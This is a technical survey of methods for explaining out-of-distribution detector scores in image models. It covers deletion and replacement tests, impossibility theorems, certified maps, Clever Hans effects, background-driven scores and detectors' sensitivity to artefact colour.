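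An experiment on image classifiers suggests that masking tests can also give a poor map a good score. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient maps from the last layer of a ResNet formed a regular grid and located objects no better than chance. Deleting the pixels on that grid still made the network's confidence drop steeply. Anani and colleagues suspect that the pattern of deleted pixels disrupted the network, even though those pixels were not relevant.

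*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains more precisely why unfamiliar masked inputs are a problem for text classifiers. If replacing some words changes a trained model's output, the replacement caused the change. But the model never saw such inputs in training, so its response depends heavily on its random starting weights and on design choices. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

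One solution is to train the model on masked copies of its training examples. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six data sets, but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. Scores on removal tests often got worse, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores easier to achieve.

Retraining suits an OOD detector less well. A detector that has learned to accept grey squares might also accept a photograph taken with something covering part of the lens. Retraining also produces a different detector, so we could not use tests on it to explain why the original rejected a photograph.

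### What should replace the region?

A better replacement can reduce the problem, although each option has its own side effects.

| Replacement | What may remain of the culprit | What may look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | Its outline | A blank area with sharp edges |
| Blur | Its colour and rough shape | A soft patch in a sharp photograph |
| Inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap | Shadows or traces that lead the model to paint a similar object | Artificial texture or changes elsewhere |
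| Content from an ID image | Anything outside the replaced area | Seams, or a familiar part in the wrong place |

Blurring a region may remove nearly everything that matters about a scratch, but it is a poor choice for purple ink because it leaves a purple smear. Replacing the region with content from an in-distribution image works best if there is a clean photograph of the same scene, since lighting and position then match. A clinic could photograph a mole before and after someone draws on the skin, but it can't do this for photographs that arrive already marked.

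Inpainting often produces the most natural-looking images, but they may still be unusual inputs for a network. The closest equivalent in Hase and colleagues' text experiments replaced words with plausible alternatives from a language model and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. Accuracy with this method was often more than 10 points below the best alternative. The two best methods were replacing the words with a standard mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to them. A vision transformer can also ignore selected patch tokens, which avoids inserting artificial pixels, but the text results don't show how this would affect an OOD score.

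An editing tool may also change more than it should. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the regions that editing tools were asked to change with the pixels that changed. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the requested region was 34.5% for one tool, and 1.14% and 0.19% for two others. If a score drops after an edit by the first tool, the cause could be a change outside the requested region.

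One can check a replacement by applying it to ID photographs that have nothing anomalous to remove. If grey squares raise their scores by 3 on average and inpainting raises them by 0.4, inpainting is the safer choice for that detector. The spread also matters, because if the effect of a grey square varies between 0 and 6, subtracting 3 from every result won't correct individual photographs.

### Gradients at an unfamiliar image

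Gradient maps avoid masks, but they have a related problem. The network had few or no training examples near the rejected image, so its gradient there may depend on chance details of training and be a poor predictor of how the score would change if someone removed the ink.

*GAIA* uses the irregularity of such gradients to detect OOD images. One version starts with the logit of the predicted class and calculates its gradient at every position of a convolutional network's feature maps. For familiar images, many of these gradients are exactly zero. For unfamiliar ones, far fewer are. GAIA calculates the share of non-zero gradients $\epsilon_k$ in each feature map $k$ and combines them into the score

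$$S = \sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}.$$

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this version accepted only 3.3% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 26.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It did worse with a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, accepting 52.9%. A second version, based on the average gradient in each feature map, accepted 37.4%, still more than the best competing method, which accepted 32.2%.

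GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers, although the paper gives no figures. The paper attributes this partly to the way transformers encode position, which makes attribution harder. Another likely reason is that many convolutional networks use an activation function whose gradient is exactly zero when a neuron is inactive. The smoother function in most vision transformers rarely produces an exact zero, so GAIA has fewer zeros to count.

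The scattered maps of OOD images, which the paper describes as meaningless, may still be faithful. If a network's output depends on small details across the image, a faithful map will look scattered. GAIA's gradients also explain class logits rather than an OOD score, but an energy map is built from the logits' gradients, so some of the irregularity probably carries over to it.

### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

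Some limits remain no matter how carefully researchers choose their test images. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, which can be an average over many inputs. It is linear if, when one model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

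The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is fairly rich, so that a model can behave one way close to an image and another way farther off. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the reference includes inputs outside the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Under these conditions, two models can behave differently near the image and still have the same map. Using the map to infer how the output responds to nearby changes may then be no better than guessing.

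An invented example with a single feature shows how completeness leads to this. Let $d$ be the darkness of an ink mark, with $d=0$ for the reference and $d=1$ for the photograph. Detector A's score rises steadily from 2 to 12 as the ink gets darker. Detector B's score rises from 2 to 14 at $d=0.8$, then falls back to 12 at $d=1$. Because the ink is the only feature, every complete method gives it a contribution of 10 for both detectors. But making the ink slightly lighter than in the photograph lowers A's score and raises B's.

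The 10 correctly describes what happens if the ink disappears entirely, but it doesn't show the effect of a small change. The gradient does, since at $d=1$ it is 10 for A and −10 for B. Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and they can be informative about very small changes. For a larger change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. A removal test does this for an OOD score if the replacement is sound.

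Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method either. The method learns an order of importance by directly minimising a loss that the user chooses, and adding the same constant to every importance value leaves the order unchanged. They discuss the internal parts of language models, but the same approach could rank image patches by how much they affect an OOD score.

The exact split of the Mahalanobis distance is complete, but the theorem is less of a problem for it. The formula fixes how the score depends on the averaged patch tokens, so detectors A and B can't both occur at that step. If a patch contributes $a_i$ to the score, slightly shrinking its token's deviation from the mean lowers the score at a rate of $2a_i$. But the layers that turn pixels into tokens are still as flexible as the theorem requires, and the split does not show how changing the pixels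 would affect the score.

### Certifying that a map is stable

Tiny changes to an image can alter an attribution map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Anani and colleagues provide a guarantee against this for individual pixels. They label each pixel by whether it is in the map's top $K$%, then repeat this for 100 copies of the image with random noise added. A pixel keeps its label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that it would get that label in more than 75% of noisy copies. Otherwise, the method abstains on that pixel.

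The mathematics of this procedure, called randomised smoothing, guarantees that the labels stay the same for any change to the image up to size

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the required share of copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all colour values. The guarantee thus covers a change of 0.10 in a single value or much smaller changes spread over the whole image. It applies to the combined map from the noisy copies, not to the original map.

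Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including the transformer ViT-B/16. To measure localisation, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and checked how many of the certified top pixels fell in the correct photograph. RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and records how the output changes, offered the best balance of stability and localisation on the transformer. LRP also did well on the convolutional networks but was not tested on the transformer.

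A map can be stable without being at all faithful to the score. For example, a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable. The grid-shaped gradient maps from the last layer of the ResNet had among the highest shares of certified pixels, although they located objects no better than chance.

The certification procedure works with any method that turns an image into a map, so it can be applied to a map of an OOD score without changing the mathematics. However, if the added noise makes an ordinary photograph look unusual to the detector, the combined map may partly reflect the detector's reaction to noise. Recomputing the OOD score on the noisy copies would show how serious this problem is.

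### Heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images

Kuturin and colleagues ran one of the most thorough recent tests on a task close to OOD detection. Their model classifies photographs in product reviews as real or AI-generated. It was trained on examples of both, so its output is not an OOD score. It combines features from a frozen vision transformer with statistics about fine pixel patterns.

One study compared 17 maps with a random map. For each map, it blurred the highest-ranked image regions step by step and measured how much the classifier's logit for "generated" fell. A map passed if it caused a larger average drop than the random map and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero. Twelve maps passed on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images.

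Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the score, was among the best methods on both sets. Its average advantage over the random map was 0.176 on the edited photographs and 0.113 on the generated images. The test may have favored occlusion because both used blur. None of the Grad-CAM variants had a clear advantage on either set.

Attention rollout came third on both sets, which is surprising because it ignores the output it is supposed to explain. Patches that send a lot of information to the rest of the network may matter for many outputs, including this one. Passing a deletion test therefore doesn't show that a map is specific to a particular score.

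Two other maps in the comparison resemble maps of OOD scores. One showed how far each patch's feature vector deviated from the average, much like a local score map. It passed the deletion test on the edited photographs but not on the generated images. The other divided the pooled image vector in proportion to its effect on the logit, much like the exact split of the Mahalanobis distance. It passed on both sets, although it overlapped with the edited areas less than a random map did. So on this classifier, a map could pass the deletion test and still look wrong to someone who knew where the edit was.

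The results also depended on the classifier. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one. Its output hardly changed in response to the edits, so there was little for any map to explain. When Kuturin and colleagues used a flat colour instead of blur with this version, a family of maps switched between better and worse than random. They did not repeat this check on the final classifier, so its rankings were tested with only one kind of replacement.

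### A test sequence for an OOD map

No single test is enough, but several together can support the claim that a rejection depended on a highlighted region. For the detector of inked skin photographs, a reasonable sequence would be:

1. Confirm that the map explains the OOD score behind the rejection and not a class logit. Also check that it isn't blank. One standard transformer method gave Kuturin and colleagues an empty map for every image because their software did not supply the gradients it needed.
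2. Randomise the network's weights and recompute the map. For a distance score, also change the reference photographs. If the map stays the same in either case, discard it.
3. Try several replacements on clean photographs and choose two that barely change their scores. Look at the spread of the changes as well as their average.
4. Replace the highlighted region in many rejected photographs and compare the drop in score with the drop from replacing other regions of the same size. The comparison should include random regions, the centre of the picture and the regions an edge detector would choose. The highlighted region should cause a clearly larger drop with both replacements.
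5. For an individual photograph, check whether the score also falls below the threshold, because a smaller drop supports a claim about the score but not about the rejection.
6. Add ink digitally to clean photographs that the detector accepts. If the ink alone turns acceptance into rejection, its location is a known cause, and a map made without access to the clean version should highlight it. The digital ink should look like real ink to the detector, or the test may reward a map for finding traces of the editing.

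## Can a map reveal that a detector rejects images for the wrong reasons?

A detector can reject the right images because of features unrelated to what is wrong with them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended gestures. Accuracy on a test set doesn't expose the fault, because the detector's answers are correct until the irrelevant features change. A map could expose it earlier by highlighting a region that should not matter.

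### Three anomaly detectors and the Clever Hans score

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for this effect in 2020 by comparing maps with the known locations of anomalies. They used MVTec AD's factory photographs and MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, such as blurring or added stripes. They trained three kinds of detector on each set. A kernel density estimator compares the pixels of a new image with those of every training image and combines the distances into a soft minimum. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the image, then measures the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. A deep one-class detector measures how far the image's features lie from a fixed centre. For the factory photographs, those features came from a pretrained convolutional network.

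They made the maps with their relevance propagation rules, set negative values to zero, and measured how well each map $m$ matched the marked defect $g$. With $g_i = 1$ for anomalous pixels and 0 for the rest, the match is the cosine similarity

$$\text{match} = \frac{\sum_i m_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}.$$

The Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC minus this match, both as percentages. A high score means the detector identifies the anomalous images but its map highlights areas other than the anomaly. For each detector, the table shows the product with the highest score. Subtracting the score from the AUROC gives the match.

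| Detector | Product | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class | toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

The toothbrush result was the highest Clever Hans score in the study. This detector is excellent by the usual standard, but its maps barely overlap with the damage.

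Kauffmann and colleagues explain the errors by the way each detector is built. In images with many thousands of pixels, all the training images lie at nearly the same distance from a new one. The soft minimum then gives them nearly equal weight, and the score becomes close to an average of squared distances. That average has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

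where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the training images. The kernel density estimator therefore compares a piece of wood with an average piece of wood, and the stripes of the grain count as large deviations. In the example map they drown out the small holes that are the real defect.

An autoencoder's map highlights the wrong region when the autoencoder reconstructs the anomaly better than the normal parts. One photograph, taken from above, shows a bottle with a large contamination in the middle. The autoencoder reproduced the contamination fairly well but reproduced fine details around the rim less accurately, so the map highlighted the rim.

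The deep one-class detector can't detect differences that its features don't capture. Those features come from a network trained to classify objects, which learns to ignore many kinds of variation, and these may include the anomaly. On a zipper that had come open, the map mostly highlighted the border between the fabric and the white background.

A classifier usually acquires a Clever Hans strategy from its data, because an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with a class. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that anomaly detectors can acquire one from their structure alone, so that more data would not help. They also tried averaging the three detectors' standardised scores, because the detectors err in different ways. On MVTec AD, the averaged score had a lower AUROC than the deep detector but also a lower Clever Hans score, although its maps were still far from the marked defects.

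### Confirming a suspicion by changing the input

A later study went further and tested what its maps suggested. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which measures the pixel distance from a new image to its nearest training images. On five MVTec AD products it had an average F1 score of 0.92. (The F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the defects and raises few false alarms.)

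The pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable part of each score came from the background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, they split the score by level of detail as well as by position. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad gradients to fine ripples. These patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so the squared distance between an image $x$ and a training image $u$ divides exactly among them:

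$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^{\top}(x-u)\big)^2.$$

The background contributions came mainly from the finest patterns, which suggests that removing fine detail from the photographs should disrupt the detector. One can test this prediction without a map. Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the program that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, replacing a crude method with one that smooths the result. Image quality improved, but the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The researchers then added a blur at the detector's input so that it could no longer use fine detail.

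| Detector | F1, crude resizing | F1, smooth resizing | With added blur, crude resizing | With added blur, smooth resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore also lost accuracy, even though it compares patch features instead of raw pixels. The blur removed almost all of the loss for both detectors and also improved their results on the original images.

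This is much better evidence than a poor match between a map and a defect, but it has limits. Smoothing lowered every image's score, so some defective products probably fell below a threshold that suited the sharper images, and a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Smoothing also changes both the defect and the background, so the experiment confirms that the detector relies on fine detail but doesn't show how much of that detail came from the background.

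The same study found reliance on irrelevant cues in general-purpose image models, whose features many OOD detectors use. Here the maps link pairs of regions to explain why a model treats two images as similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, a convolutional version of CLIP relied on a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal feature maps that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0%.

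PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, relied on written annotations when it compared chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. A classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy overall, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the more varied of two sources, though that was only 10 of 25 images. These experiments measured classification, so we can only infer that an OOD score computed from the same features would also react to logos and captions.

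### Watermarks on photographs of horses

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner. Earlier research found that a classifier recognised horses by this watermark and failed when researchers removed it. Liznerski and colleagues ran a similar test on FCDD, the network whose heatmap values add up to its anomaly score. They trained it with ImageNet photographs as the normal images and horses as the anomalies, so the heatmap should highlight the horses.

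On pictures with a watermark, the map's values were high in the corner and low elsewhere. On other pictures it highlighted bars and fences, probably because many horses in the collection are jumping over bars or standing in enclosures. The horses did not get the highest values. Here the data caused the problem, because the watermark did help tell the two groups apart during training.

The experiment consists of example heatmaps, but they are stronger evidence than the toothbrush maps because a bright corner in an FCDD map means that the corner's receptive fields supplied most of the score. Removing the watermark would still be worthwhile, because it would show whether the detector rejects the image without it.

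### Is the detector at fault, or the map?

For other detectors, a map that misses the defect has several possible explanations, and some of them clear the detector.

The map may be wrong. To produce the toothbrush maps, relevance has to pass back through all the layers of a convolutional network, and it can end up in the wrong place. The autoencoder's maps have a more specific weakness, which is that their rule treats the reconstruction as fixed even though the network computes it from the whole image. The contamination in the middle of the bottle could therefore have disturbed the reconstruction of the rim. If so, the large errors at the rim were caused by the contamination, and the map showed where the errors appeared but not what caused them.

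The measure of agreement can also be low when a detector uses only part of the defect. Suppose a defect covers 30 by 30 pixels, and a detector responds only to the 116 pixels along its edge. A perfectly faithful map would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{116/900}$, or about 36%. With a perfect AUROC, the Clever Hans score would be 64, higher than the kernel density estimator's score on wood, even though everything the detector used was part of the defect.

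A third possibility is that the map explains the whole score when the decision depends on a small part of it. Suppose that wood grain adds 90 points to the score of every photograph, a hole adds 5, and the threshold is 93. The detector accepts sound wood at 90, rejects wood with a hole at 95, and makes no mistakes. A faithful map of a rejected photograph assigns about 95% of the score to the grain, but the hole is the reason for the rejection, because filling it in would bring the score back to 90. The grain didn't separate good pieces from bad ones in this test, but relying on it is still a weakness, since a batch of wood with stronger stripes could push sound pieces over the threshold.

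This may explain how such detectors reach an AUROC of 95%. A detector cannot rank defective products above good ones using a feature unrelated to the defects. Either the highlighted feature happened to accompany the defects in the test photographs, or the defects contributed more to the ranking than the map suggests.

Two edits can distinguish these cases. One replaces the defect with normal material, and the other replaces the region that the map highlights but leaves the defect alone. If repairing the toothbrush's bristles leaves the score high while replacing the highlighted region lowers it, the detector rejects the image for the wrong reason. If only the repair lowers the score, the problem is in the map or the measure of agreement. If both edits lower it, the detector uses both regions, and the sizes of the drops show how much it uses each. Maps of normal images also help, because they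 would immediately show the grain's 90 points.

The 2020 study relies on its maps and an analysis of each detector's structure, and makes no edits of this kind. Its conclusion is best supported for the kernel density estimator, because the formula alone shows that the detector compares each image with an average. The evidence is weakest for the toothbrushes, where the low match depends on a map computed through a deep network.

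### Can a map reveal a flaw that nobody suspects?

Everyone who saw the horse maps could recognise a watermark as irrelevant. In practice, an engineer doesn't know what might be wrong with a detector. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers whose flaws they had created.

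They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with two convolutional networks. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images of other classes. If the model's prediction changed to the signal's class for more than 85% of these images, the model counted as flawed. If it changed for fewer than 10% with each of the three signals, the model counted as sound. Because the model's behaviour had already established whether it was flawed, any disagreement with a map could be counted as the map's error.

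They compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the added signal, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. On flawed models, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88 when the added signal was a tag. The same methods scored only 0.13 to 0.35 when it was a blurred background, even though the images contained the blur and the model had learned to rely on it.

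Sound models caused false alarms. The table compares the maps from the dog classifiers when the picture contained a tag.

| Method | Similarity to the ideal tag map, flawed model | Similarity to the ideal tag map, sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

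With plain gradients, the sound model's maps highlighted the tag more clearly than the flawed model's did. The maps separated the two models better on the hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 with integrated gradients, for example), but the sound model's maps still looked suspicious. A tag may affect a sound model slightly without changing its answer, and a map that shows only relative amounts can make that slight effect look important.

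The hardest case is an image without the signal, and an unsuspecting engineer may have only such images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of flawed and sound models then look too similar to raise concern. Their figures for the tag support this better for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, than for the other three methods, which were between 0.32 and 0.42. By the paper's own guide, that lower range is mostly weak similarity. Even where the maps differ, an engineer with only one model would have no second map for comparison.

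They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any explanation, the median answer for a flawed model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about irrelevant signals. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept chosen in advance.

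Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity measure. For a simple task with drawn shapes, they made ideal maps that highlight exactly the right thing and random maps of noise. On the measure for known signals, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the random ones 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values below 0.005 for unrelated natural images, so the problem may be worse for these simple shapes than for X-rays. Still, the scores are hard to interpret without a random map for comparison.

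Their alternative is to train a second network to recognise flawed models from their maps. For each artefact (a square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. The second network learned from the maps of 140 of them and then classified maps from the other 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is no better than guessing. With integrated gradients, it scored 72% to 83% on flat drawn shapes and 99% to 100% on rendered three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was at least 98% even when the image contained no artefact and belonged to a class that the artefact had never appeared with.

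Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot see the differences that this network uses. The network also learned from dozens of models with the flaw it was trained to detect, an advantage that an engineer lacks. Their result shows that a flaw leaves traces in the maps, but not that someone with only one model and no reason to suspect the flaw could find them.

Both studies tested classifiers, so their figures may not hold for maps of OOD scores, but the D2Neighbors case suggests that the same difficulty arises there. Its pixel maps showed signs of a problem in the background, but the cause became visible only after the researchers chose to look at fine detail. A user who expects the cause to be an object or a mark is unlikely to suspect the resizing program.

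### Evidence that backgrounds drive OOD scores

Researchers can also look for wrong reasons without relying on a map. The evidence about backgrounds is especially clear for models that estimate how probable an image is. Such a model gives each pixel $x_d$ a probability based on the pixels before it, and the OOD score is the sum

$$S(x) = -\sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on small pictures of clothing and tested whether its likelihoods could separate them from handwritten digits. The AUROC was 9.1%, which means the model gave the digit a higher likelihood than the clothing in about 91% of pairs. The share of black background pixels explained much of this, since it had a correlation of 0.85 with an image's likelihood. Black pixels are easy to predict, and the digit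 images have more of them.

Suppose each black pixel adds 0.1 to the score and every other pixel adds 4. A digit with 634 black and 150 other pixels scores 663, while a shirt with 384 black and 400 other pixels scores 1,638. The model rejects the shirt because it fills more of the frame.

To correct this, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on copies of the clothing pictures in which they had replaced some pixels at random. The noise destroys the shapes of the clothes, so this model mainly learns what backgrounds look like. The new score subtracts the second model's result from the first:

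$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x) = -\log p(x) + \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

In the example, suppose the background model's sum counts 0.1 for each black pixel, 4 for each digit pixel and 5 for each shirt pixel, since it has learned less about shirts than the first model has. The digit's score is then 0 and the shirt's is −400, which puts them in the right order. In the experiment, the AUROC rose to 99.6%. The method also solves the wood-grain problem, because it removes what every image has in common. Both scores are sums over pixels, and maps of them agreed with the correlation, with the background dominating the first score and the objects dominating the second. The method did need some OOD images, from a third collection, to choose the amount of noise.

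In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) studied transformers using Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They trained classifiers on this collection, then computed the energy score for landscapes with no bird, which a detector that relies on birds should reject.

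| Network | AUROC | Empty landscapes accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 91.0% | 56.8% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 87.0% | 62.2% |
| ViT-Ti/16 (transformer) | 71.6% | 79.5% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 (convolutional) | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The convolutional network accepted nearly all of the landscapes, which had familiar backgrounds but no birds. The largest transformer did much better but still accepted more than half. Testing other pictures without birds, such as kitchens, would show how much of this is due to land and water in particular.

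Transformers may not have this advantage in general. On photographs of faces, where the misleading feature was gender, ViT-B/16 and the same convolutional network were close, at 88.4% and 85.3%. All the networks in the table were also pretrained on a very large collection, ImageNet-21k. Among networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, the transformers changed their classification more often than the convolutional networks when Ghosal and colleagues swapped the background behind a bird.

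They also used attention rollout to map which patches of a bird picture received the most attention in ViT-B/16. The maps highlighted beaks, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. Yet an energy detector built on the same model accepts most landscapes without a bird. This simple test reveals a dependence on backgrounds that someone who saw only the maps would miss. The two results are compatible because rollout doesn't use the energy score.

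Recent work on CLIP tries to reduce this dependence during training. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines background-class correlation as the statistical link between a kind of background and a class. Dogs often appear on grass, so grass can raise the probability of "dog" for an image of something else, such as the fox on the lawn. Their dogs-on-grass example motivates the method but does not measure the effect's strength.

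The method counts a patch as background if the correct class is not among the patch's best matches. It pushes the class probabilities of background patches towards an even spread, and pushes harder on patches that seem closely linked to the class, based on CLIP's attention between each patch and the global token. Both steps rely on CLIP's patch tokens and attention being meaningful at each position, which is doubtful because other researchers have found inverted patch scores and attention on empty walls. The training may still improve detection, but that would not prove that the selected patches caused the errors.

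In most of these cases, the background makes a detector accept an image it should reject. Maps of rejected images rarely show this problem because the affected images were accepted. Finding it requires mapping accepted images too and keeping the negative values, which mark the regions that made an image look familiar.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues made a more general criticism of the scores themselves in 2025, arguing that detectors built on ordinary classifiers cannot determine whether an image comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits and scores based on features can both lead a detector to reject familiar images or accept unfamiliar ones. A familiar image that could belong to two classes may be rejected because the classifier is uncertain about its label. A detector built on a classifier of cars and trucks may confidently accept an image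 of a dog that happens to have the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

To find out how much a better score could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have those OOD images for training. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet images from the harder OOD collections, using features from two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features. They also argue that larger models, ensembles and training with examples of outliers do not solve the basic problem, and that generative models also have limitations.

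If this is right, a detector can reject some images for a wrong reason that no check of locations will find. A detector that uses the maximum softmax probability may reject a photograph of a cat beside a dog because the classifier splits its probability between two known classes. The map would highlight the animals and overlap well with the objects, so it would look fine, even though nothing in the picture is unfamiliar.

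A defender of these detectors can reply that they often only need to flag predictions that may be wrong. If a clinic wants to know when to distrust a classifier's diagnosis, uncertainty about the label is a good reason to call a doctor, whether or not the photograph comes from a new distribution. This argument doesn't cover images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

Another reply is that an indirect measure can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The Mahalanobis distance did so with a vision transformer in a comparison by Karmacharya and colleagues. How far such results carry over to deployment depends on whether the unfamiliar images there resemble those in the benchmarks.

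The linear test also does not rule out better detectors. It used features from near the end of each network, and a more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might extract information that the linear one could not. Voyager already uses scores from several layers of CLIP, which learned from captions that describe far more than a fixed list of classes. CLIP's features may therefore distinguish a fox from a dog even when the detector's list contains only dogs.

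## What does a faithful map leave out?

A map can pass every faithfulness test without showing which property of a region raised the score, such as an ink mark's colour or its sharp edges.

The exact split of the Mahalanobis distance shows how this information disappears. If one first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated, vary equally and average zero over the training images, the score of $N$ averaged patch tokens is

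$$S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N}\,p_{ij}\,g_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of patch $i$ and $g_j$ is that feature's average over the patches. The terms form a table with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. A map shows only the row totals.

Suppose an image has one patch of ink and one of plain skin, and the model has two features, one for colour and one for edges. If the ink's token is (4, 2) and the skin's is (0, 0), the average is (2, 1), and the ink contributes 4 through colour and 1 through edges. If the ink's token is (2, 4) instead, it contributes 1 through colour and 4 through edges. The map gives 5 to the ink and 0 to the skin in both cases.

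The column totals would show the difference. But in a real network, the columns rarely have such clear meanings, because a single feature tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers who want to explain what a detector responded to therefore usually start by looking for columns with clearer meanings.

### Ink that looks like the lesion

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 OOD detectors in 3,795 configurations and found that an artefact's colour can greatly affect how easily detectors catch it. Their images showed skin lesions, chest X-rays, pills and metal nuts, and they labelled the artefacts in 11,355 of them by colour. Most detectors caught an artefact more easily when it resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to use. This goes against the usual assumption that OOD images get harder to detect as they become more like the training data.

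The Invisible Gorilla effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

For the skin photographs, they measured the distance between an artefact's average colour and a lesion's. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. They did the same for the colour charts that some clinicians place beside a lesion, counting red, orange and yellow as similar. The table shows AUROCs in percent for three of the scores.

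| Network | Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| ResNet18 | Nearest neighbours | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| ResNet18 | Maximum softmax probability | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | Mahalanobis distance | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Nearest neighbours | 82.2 | 70.3 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
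| ViT-B/32 | Maximum softmax probability | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |

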